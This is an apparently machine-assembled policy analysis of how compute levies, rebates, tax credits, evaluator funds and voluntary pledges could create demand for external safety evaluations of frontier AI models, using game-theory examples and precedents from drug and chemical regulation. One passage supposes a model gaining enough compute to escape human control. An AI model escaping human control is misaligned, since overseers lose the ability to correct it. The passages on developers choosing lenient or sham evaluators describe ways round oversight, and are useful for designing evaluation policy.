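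### From a levy to a rebate

A levy alone gives a developer no reason to buy an evaluation, because the developer owes the same amount with or without one, so *O* stays at zero in the base case. The levy may even reduce demand. At $3 per chip-hour, it would add $0.6 million to *C*, as counting the evaluation against a cap did, and lower *W* from $1.5 million to $0.9 million. If the levy also led the developer to train a smaller model, *D* and *S* would tend to shrink, as they would under an unlinked cap. Exempting evaluations from the levy would only remove the extra cost.

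A rebate for evaluated models works like a risk multiplier. Jensen's own summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better".

A levy that adds 1% to the price of compute could fund such a rebate and make outside evaluation worthwhile for developers that would otherwise refuse it even if it were free. At $2 per chip-hour, the $500 million training run in the base case uses 250 million chip-hours, so a levy of 2 cents per chip-hour would cost the developer $5 million. If the government refunded this after an evaluation, *W* would rise from $1.5 million to $6.5 million. For the developer that had already tested its model in-house, *W* would rise from −$0.1 million to $4.9 million, the most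 it would pay for an evaluation.

Whether developers want a strict evaluation depends on what they must do to get the refund. If any result from an approved evaluator is enough, a strict test doesn't put the refund at risk, and the developer in the base case would still prefer the real evaluation to a sham by $0.7 million. If the refund requires a good result, the developer would prefer the sham once the real evaluation added more than a 14% risk of losing the $5 million. With a $60 million refund, an added risk of about 1.2% would be enough to make it switch. Large refunds that require a good result therefore encourage developers to look for lenient evaluators. Refunding the tax whatever the result avoids that problem but doesn't give developers any extra reward for building a safe model. A government could combine the two by offering a refund for being evaluated and a modest discount for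 doing well.

Neither kind of refund would stop the developer that had tested in-house from preferring a sham, unless the government refused to accept one.

Rebates can also increase the use of compute. In the first section's example, a developer used 100 million chip-hours under a levy of $3 per chip-hour. A 20% discount would cut the levy to $2.40 and raise the developer's use to 112 million chip-hours. The government could avoid this increase by paying a fixed sum for each evaluated model instead of discounting each chip-hour. It would need to cap the payment at the levy the developer owed, or companies might train small models just to collect refunds.

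A levy avoids two of the problems with risk-weighted permits. The government can bill developers after they have trained and tested a model, and a discount fixed by law in dollars per chip-hour keeps its value when other developers earn it too.

### Three ways to spend the money

The simplest option is to treat the levy as general revenue or spend it on something unrelated to evaluation, which has no effect on *W*. Most current proposals for taxing AI infrastructure do this. For example, Rep. Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax data centres' electricity and put a fifth of the revenue into the federal fund for cleaning up hazardous waste.

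A second option is a tax credit for spending on safety. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development, limited to spending above the previous year's level. Companies would have to publish their findings, with some redactions, and maintain a public risk-management policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

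ARI does not list outside evaluation among the eight kinds of work that would qualify for the credit. If evaluation fees did qualify, the developer in the base case would get a quarter of the fee back, so it would pay up to $2 million instead of $1.5 million. For a developer with a negative *W*, the credit would make no difference unless it also covered internal costs such as staff time.

The rule about the previous year's spending would weaken the incentive further. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety last year and adds a $2 million evaluation this year. It gets a $0.5 million credit this year, but nothing next year if it spends the same $102 million. It could earn more credit by buying two evaluations every second year, a pattern a regulator is unlikely to want.

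Income tax credits also have little immediate value to a company that owes no income tax. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. ARI's credit would help them now only if the government paid it in cash. A credit against a compute levy would avoid this problem, because a company owes the levy whether or not it makes a profit.

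In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for safety research, and would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Because the credit depends on how much a developer spends, it gives developers no reason to avoid evaluations that might find problems. Taking back benefits could give them a reason, because each evaluation would add a chance of losing those benefits. A limit that applies only after someone shows that a model is dangerous has a similar effect. If so, the government would have to require evaluations or make developers pass them before receiving the benefits.

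The third option is a fund that hires the evaluators. The developer would pay the levy in any case, but the fund would choose the evaluator, agree on the scope of the work and pay the fee. It could also pay for more rigorous tests than a developer would buy. Doubling the sensitivity of the base-case test was worth $2 million to the developer but $20 million to society, so a fund acting for the public should be willing to pay up to ten times as much for it.

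The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts this year's spending on data centres by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion. A 0.01% tax on that spending would raise $70 million, which is small by the industry's standards but about as much as the donations that METR announced in August.

A fund still needs the developer's cooperation, since a developer with a negative *W* will turn away even a free evaluator. A legal duty to give access would solve this, as would a partial refund of the levy. The fund would also become the client that evaluators have to please. This is an improvement if the people running the fund want faults found, but not if the industry controls its board or a government wants a favoured company to do well.

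Drug regulation offers a working precedent. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, and the FDA uses the money to employ reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The company can't choose its reviewer, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. This separates payment from the result much more than a contract between a developer and an evaluator does.

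However, the drug industry still has some influence over the arrangement. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with drug companies, including how quickly it aims to finish reviews. An AI fund that relied on temporary legislation could face similar pressure to promise fast tests. The FDA also mostly reviews trials that companies run themselves, while an AI fund would pay for independent tests. Drug companies have to cooperate with the FDA because they can't sell a new drug without its approval.

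### Is it better to fix the price or the quantity?

A tax fixes the price of using compute and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the opposite. Economists usually compare the two with a model from Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, it could get the same result with either policy. The choice matters when the regulator must set the policy before discovering that it misjudged that value.

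Suppose the regulator expects the first section's figures to hold for the whole industry, so that an extra chip-hour costs $2 and is worth 10 − 0.05*c* dollars. It also believes that when the industry uses 100 million chip-hours, one more does $3 of harm to other people. A levy of $3 per chip-hour and a cap of 100 million chip-hours then look equally good. If a new product unexpectedly raises the value of an extra chip-hour to 12 − 0.05*c* dollars, use rises to 140 million chip-hours under the levy but stays at 100 million under the cap.

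| Harm from an extra chip-hour | Best total use | Loss to society under the levy | Loss to society under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $3 | 140 million | $0 | $40 million |
| $3 at 100 million, rising by 20 cents per extra million | 108 million | $128 million | $8 million |

If *v* is how steeply the value of compute falls, *h* is how steeply the harm rises, and *e* is the typical size of the regulator's error about the value, the average advantage of a levy over a cap is

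*e*²(*v* − *h*) / 2*v*²

The levy is better than the cap when *v* is greater than *h*. In the example, *e* is 2 and *v* is 0.05, so the levy is $40 million better when *h* is zero and $120 million worse when *h* is 0.2. The regulator's uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't favour either policy in the basic model, because it would make both wrong by the same amount.

Whether a levy or a cap suits AI better probably depends on which harm the policy is meant to reduce. Each extra chip-hour may add about the same harm from electricity use or routine misuse, however much compute is already in use, which favours a levy. If a little more compute could take a model past the point where it can help build a weapon or escape human control, the harm rises steeply and a cap is safer. A breakthrough might also make compute both more valuable and more dangerous. A levy would then let developers expand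 just as the danger increased, which strengthens the case for a cap.

Compute is a crude measure of risk, and neither a levy nor a cap can correct for that. A regulator would also need some idea of where harm begins to rise steeply, so it has its own reason to pay for evaluations.

The choice also affects how well a developer can predict its reward for an evaluation. The following table shows what a 20% discount would be worth if the industry had only one developer, ignoring any extra compute the discount led it to use.

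| Value of an extra chip-hour | Discount on a $3 levy | Discount on permits under a 100 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected (8 − 0.05*c*) | $36 million | $20 million |
| As expected (10 − 0.05*c*) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Higher than expected (12 − 0.05*c*) | $84 million | $100 million |

The reward for external evaluation varies less under a tax than under a cap. This matters to a developer that has to book an evaluator months ahead, and to an evaluator deciding whether to hire. A regulator that prefers a cap could narrow the difference by setting a minimum price for permits, so that the reward doesn't disappear when demand for compute is weak.

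### Which proposals would tax compute?

Politicians have proposed many taxes on AI, but few of those taxes would fall on compute itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* includes taxes on data centres, chips, tokens and cloud services, but has no separate entry for a tax per FLOP or per chip-hour.

| Tax | What the bill depends on | Relation to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre receipts | Revenue from data-centre services | Indirect, and includes computing unrelated to AI |
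| Data-centre electricity | Power used | Fairly close, but efficient chips owe less per FLOP |
| Chips | Purchase, import or export of chips | Taxes capacity, so an idle chip costs as much as a busy one |
| Tokens | AI output sold to final users | Covers part of inference and no training |
| FLOP | Operations performed | Direct |

The most prominent proposal is Senator Ron Wyden's tax on data centres' gross receipts, which would fund help for workers. His committee staff outlined it in August 2026, and he released the draft text on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The staff paper suggested a low single-digit rate, but Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) notes that the draft leaves the rate "to be determined", with a higher rate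 for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10% of gross revenue.

A receipts tax could easily miss AI training, because a company that trains a model in its own data centre makes no sale. To address this, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff proposes calculating a minimum level of receipts for the largest companies. This minimum would include part of the cost of their buildings and equipment, their spending on rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin. The change would tax training and tie a company's bill more closely to the resources it uses.

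Even so, the tax would reduce compute use only slightly. If data centres passed on all of a 3% tax, a $2 chip-hour would cost 6 cents more, and the developer in the first section would cut its use from 160 million chip-hours to 158.8 million. Gallego's 10% tax would cut it to 156 million. Neither tax is linked to evaluation, so neither would create demand for it.

An electricity tax is closer to a compute levy. Virginia has enacted the first state excise on data centres' power consumption (TaxProf Blog, *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*, 2026), but it kept its sales tax exemption for their equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a federal tax on data centres' energy use, under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (quoted in Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). These taxes are also likely to be small compared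 with the price of compute. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour adds one cent to a $2 chip-hour.

A chip tax has a different effect because the company pays it only once. A 10% tax on a $30,000 chip is $3,000, or about 11 cents per hour if the chip runs for 28,000 hours over four years. But once the company has bought the chip, it saves no tax by using it less. The company might also train several models on the chip, so a government would find it hard to decide how much of the tax to refund when one of them did well in an evaluation.

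*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens that would add a percentage to the price of a model's output. If the tax were 10% and a customer's bill were $1,000, the AI company would owe $100. The tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else, and it would exclude training. Because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, the paper proposes separate rates for different families of models.

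Under the proposal, cloud companies would check developers' token counts in three stages. A cloud company would first try to verify the count without access to the model's internal workings. If that failed, it would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. Developers might have to give outsiders considerable access, but only for counting tokens, which is much closer to a compute audit than to a safety evaluation.

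Congress may act on data centres soon, though it may not choose a levy. Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) argues that removing existing tax breaks would be easier than passing a new excise tax, because some Republicans already support removing them. Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass any of the proposals as a standalone bill but could add them to a larger one. Ending a tax break would make data centres more expensive to build without rewarding developers for external safety evaluation.

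### Objections to taxing compute

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues that a compute tax would slow the productivity gains from AI, particularly at small firms, and push investment abroad. Ostertag also thinks the tax would do little to protect the tax base, and that AI is unlikely to cause the mass unemployment it is meant to address.

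Her last two arguments concern taxes meant to replace lost revenue or support workers. Ramzanali disagrees with her about the tax base, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour and the law taxes capital more lightly. But the case for a levy to fund evaluations doesn't depend on who is right.

The productivity argument is a serious objection to a large levy. The $3 levy in the first section's example reduces the developer's compute use by 37.5%, which costs it $90 million in lost value on top of the tax. A 2-cent levy would reduce its use by only 0.4 million chip-hours, at a loss of about $4,000. A government that wanted to slow AI development would need a levy of around $3, but one that only wanted more evaluations could use the 2-cent levy.

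The concern that a tax would push investment abroad is harder to dismiss. Ostertag notes that AI companies are already looking at Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as sites for data centres. The Tax Foundation warns that denying data centres full and immediate deductions for equipment may also drive AI investment overseas. Wyden's staff reply that demand is strong enough for companies to keep building in the US, but they acknowledge that foreign data centres serving American customers need further thought. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where people use a model, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving their data centres. A government could similarly tax the compute used to train any model sold in its market, but it would then need reliable compute audits in other countries.

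Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also reply that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This avoids the competitive problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for the incentives.

Another objection to taxes on receipts is that a company owes them even when it makes little profit. If a data centre keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, a 3% tax on receipts takes 30% of its profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that Wyden's excise could push the total tax on data centres above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. A levy that is fully refunded to developers for evaluated models would largely avoid this problem.

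A refund conflicts with tax neutrality, the idea that taxes should treat similar businesses alike. Thomson Reuters describes neutrality as a common theme among experts who have analysed the AI tax proposals. Supporters of a refund would have to argue that evaluated and unevaluated models are not alike, because an unevaluated model exposes other people to a risk that nobody independent has checked. Some groups already want the tax treatment of data centres to depend on what their operators do. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, suggests adjusting an energy tax when an operator cuts household electricity rates by at least 1%. A tax office could check that condition from electricity bills, but it would have to rely on an evaluator's judgement to adjust a tax for safety.

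## Can voluntary commitments keep developers paying for evaluation?

A voluntary commitment doesn't give a developer any legal permission (*A*) or reduce its compute bill (*O*), so it has to create demand through *S*, the value of trust. Promising an outside evaluation can build trust by signaling that the developer expects to do well in one. It also exposes the developer to blame if it breaks the promise, so skipping the evaluation would damage trust more than if it had promised nothing.

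### When does silence look bad?

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers will reveal their quality without being forced to. Imagine five developers that each hold a private evaluation result. If customers saw the results, their trust would be worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million to the respective developers. If nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as average, and their trust is worth $6 million to each. The best two therefore gain by publishing. The average for the remaining three is then $4 million, so the third publishes too. The fourth follows because staying silent would now earn it only $3 million. Customers can then infer that the last developer has the worst result.

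The argument holds only if getting and publishing a result is cheap. If it costs $3.5 million, the same as *C* in the base case, only the best developer publishes, because it gains $4 million by doing so. Customers then credit the other four with $5 million each, and the second-best would gain only $3 million by publishing, which is less than the cost.

Customers must also know that a silent developer is hiding a bad result. Suppose they think it is just as likely to be an untested developer of average quality. Silence is then worth $4.5 million, and the two weakest developers both keep quiet. This gives a developer that suspects a fault a reason to avoid testing. The argument also fails if customers can't tell a sham result from a real one, or don't care about the risk because it falls on other people.

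If customers do punish silence, *S* in the base case might rise from $1 million to $4 million:

*W* = 4 + 4 − 3.5 = $4.5 million

The developer would pay three times as much as before. But if a rival skips evaluation and loses no customers, silence is evidently harmless, so *S* falls back to $1 million and *W* to $1.5 million. One careless company with a popular product could therefore reduce demand for evaluation across the industry.

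Customers who punish silence don't necessarily make developers want a strict test. The developer that had already tested its model in-house would now pay up to $2.9 million for a real evaluation, which it previously refused, but it would pay $3.8 million for a sham.

The blame for breaking a promise can add to these sums. If breaking it would cost a developer $10 million in lost trust, and outsiders have a 40% chance of noticing, the promise adds $4 million to *W*. A promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate" adds almost nothing, because nobody can prove that the developer broke it. A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, which may attract less blame.

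### Agreements with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a stronger kind of promise, in which two developers agree to be safe and face a penalty if they cheat. The developers are in a race where unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but risk losing their gains in a disaster. Bova and colleagues later adapted this race model to study auditors.

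With a prize of 100, speeds of 1 for a safe developer and 1.5 for an unsafe one, and a 60% risk of disaster, each developer's average payoff per unit of time is roughly as follows, leaving out the small costs and income along the way:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, so it gets 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 against one. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were safe. In the dilemma zone, developers stay unsafe although safety would leave them all better off. If *s* is the unsafe speed, this zone covers risks from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these are the earlier figures of 33% and 78%.

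Han and colleagues compare penalties for all unsafe developers with penalties only for those that signed an agreement and broke it. In their model, a blanket penalty can do harm when the risk is below the dilemma zone. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers get 60 each, more than the 50 they would get by being safe, but a penalty that is effective and easy to impose stops them from developing unsafely. When signing is voluntary, they can refuse to sign and carry on without being penalized.

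Inside the dilemma zone, the agreement helps because signers behave safely only with other signers. A developer that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and gets a payoff of 30, while two honest signers get 50 each. However, a developer can still cheat by signing and then behaving unsafely. In one version of the model, an honest signer can punish the cheat by cutting its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while its own speed falls only from 1 to 0.7, so the honest signer still wins. If punishing the cheat brings the honest signer to a complete stop, some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, but halving the penalty's strength gives worse results in the dilemma zone.

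The model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, which weakens the case against blanket penalties. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers together make 120 per unit of time, compared with 100 if they are safe. They also finish races 1.5 times as fast, so they cause an average of 0.3 disasters per unit of time. If each disaster did more than about 67 in damage to outsiders, or two-thirds of the prize, the faster race would be worse for society.

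The model also assumes that a developer finds out in the next round whether its rival cheated. Real developers can't see inside each other's laboratories. An outside evaluator could supply that information, although the model has no evaluators or fees. These agreements work because each developer's promise depends on its rivals being safe too, but most promises in the AI industry have no such condition. A developer that promises to be safe whatever its rivals do can end up with the zero in the table.

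### Promises tied to compute and capability

Early commitments often used compute to schedule tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute). OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for them after every doubling. A sixteenfold increase would therefore have required two rounds of testing at Anthropic and four at OpenAI. The companies' own staff could run all of these tests, so the schedules created little direct demand for external evaluators.

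At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what the company would do if it couldn't keep a model below them. Several companies missed the deadline, and METR counted 12 published policies in March 2025, some from companies that joined after the summit. The signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", so a company could keep both promises without hiring an evaluator.

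A promise measured in compute is no easier to enforce if outsiders can't measure the compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a team working on the control of very capable AI. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. The promise's wording left room for dispute, because if OpenAI's total compute later quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total. A compute audit could have settled how much the team received, but the promise didn't include one.

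Anthropic's original policy also committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A careless rival could therefore keep Anthropic from pausing.

Demand for outside review continued after the pledge ended. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). One possible reason is that a bad result now has less serious consequences for Anthropic. Under a strict pledge to pause, a critical evaluation could have stopped a valuable project, which would have given Anthropic a strong reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

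METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests Anthropic was willing to accept at least some unwelcome findings.

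The disagreement also shows how much discretion a capability threshold can leave. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of capabilities progress compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, thinks Anthropic already has.

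METR estimated that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The policy uses a slightly different baseline, but the interval is too wide to show whether progress had doubled either way. If a company must act when it crosses a threshold this hard to measure, it can honestly choose an interpretation that lets it delay.

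### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

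National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test, who qualifies as independent, or whether anyone must publish the findings. It has no penalties either. A signatory could probably satisfy it with a process audit, which would bring little business to sellers of model evaluations.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. The others get less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

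OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Their terms with OpenAI are narrower than METR's terms with Anthropic. The following table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models and records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
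| Publication | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't "employee-level". Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers compute costs and approves the staff who take part. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

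Altman's pledge gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

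Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI described the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. A later, weaker promise can therefore reduce the blame for falling short of a stronger one. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI.

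It is hard to say how much of this demand comes from the promises themselves. The Hugging Face attack would have increased the value of outside reassurance anyway. California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In an 11-week study that began before the September pledges, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating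 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His explanation is plausible, but customers can't reward a developer for rigorous evaluation if they have no way to check the rigour.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, between the pledges and the new programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

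OpenAI disputes that it punished the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also said OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

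OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did include METR in the November programme, but with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

The dismissals could make evaluations less rigorous even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three decisions. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. An employee who worries about losing their job may answer only the evaluator's exact question and not mention other problems they know about, which would make promised access less useful. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved.

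### What happened when chemical companies made promises?

The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary commitments. Its Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association adopted it in 1988 and required members to follow the programme's safety and environmental codes, but there was initially no outside certification.

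*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, adjusting for size and industry, and found that members improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

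The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 69%. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If AI commitments follow the same pattern, developers will more reliably keep promises to look for faults that would hurt their own business than promises to look for faults that would mainly hurt others.

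The US Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies as a whole met the final target a year early. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied 123 chemical companies and credited the programme with a significant reduction. But Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals that companies had to phase out by law and found no reduction in several major industries. Studies of AI pledges will also have to separate the effects of pledges from those of laws, since California, Illinois and the EU now require some of what developers had already promised.

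Participants in a voluntary programme may also have performed better before they joined. Arbel reports that workplaces in a US safety recognition scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Workplaces need a good safety record to join, so the comparison is weak evidence that the scheme made them safer. Membership could still work as a signal, since that only requires it to help customers choose careful companies.

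From 2005, the US chemical association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. A company could pass this process audit without any outside measurement of its emissions. An AI accord that requires auditors to check only whether a company's controls work could leave a similar gap.

### Do promises lead to laws or prevent them?

Arbel argues that rewarding voluntary safety work helps prepare for stronger regulation. Companies develop methods and institutions that a later law can rely on, and common practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases. Volvo fitted three-point seat belts nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own safety body before regulators adopted similar norms. The accord also suggests that it may eventually make sense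 to turn its steps into law.

The Volvo example offers only limited encouragement for frontier AI. A carmaker can sell seat belts as a benefit because they protect the buyer, but an evaluation of whether a model can help build a weapon mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers.

The opposing view is that companies make promises to prevent laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that clean up just enough that campaigning for a law is not worth the public's effort. They found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $10 million, and a voluntary evaluation would lower the chance of that law from 50% to 30%. The evaluation then adds $2 million to *W*. If the threat of a law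 disappears for other reasons, the developer loses that $2 million benefit, and has less reason to keep its promise if it was only trying to prevent regulation.

So far, AI developers' promises haven't prevented regulation in the US states. California, New York and Illinois all legislated after the Seoul commitments, and their laws rely on the same kind of published framework that developers first wrote voluntarily. California and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. It's unclear whether the promises have held off regulation in Congress, where there are several bills but no evaluation duty. Anthropic's draft would write some outside evaluation into federal law and override some state rules.

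The wording of a voluntary commitment probably affects whether it helps legislators write a law or helps companies delay one. If a commitment specifies how many evaluators a company will admit, what they can see and when they can publish, legislators can copy those terms and check whether companies kept them. A commitment to work with an unspecified auditor gives legislators much less to copy, but a company can still cite it as a reason to delay legislation.

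## What do pollution markets and pollution audits show?

Compute permits are modeled on pollution markets, which have run long enough for researchers to check the results. Those results depend heavily on how the regulator learns what each company emits. A monitor can measure the pollution, or an auditor can take samples and report them. With carbon offsets, a verifier has to judge how much pollution there would have been without the project.

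| Case | What the regulator needs to know | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide market | Tons of one gas leaving a chimney | A continuous monitor in the chimney |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Pollutants in a plant's waste water and smoke | Samples taken by an auditor |
| Carbon offsets | Emissions that a project prevented | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

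### How did trading cut sulphur dioxide?

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain that harms forests and lakes. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 capped yearly sulphur dioxide emissions, mainly from power stations, and let companies trade permits within the cap.

Weisbach's *Regulatory Trading* explains the benefit of trading with two plants, High and Low, named for their costs of cutting pollution. Each emits 100 units, and the government wants to halve the total. To add invented costs to his example, suppose that cutting *x* units costs Low *x*² dollars and High 3*x*² dollars.

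| | Low cuts | High cuts | Low's cost | High's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 50 | 50 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| After trading | 75 | 25 | $5,625 | $1,875 | $7,500 |

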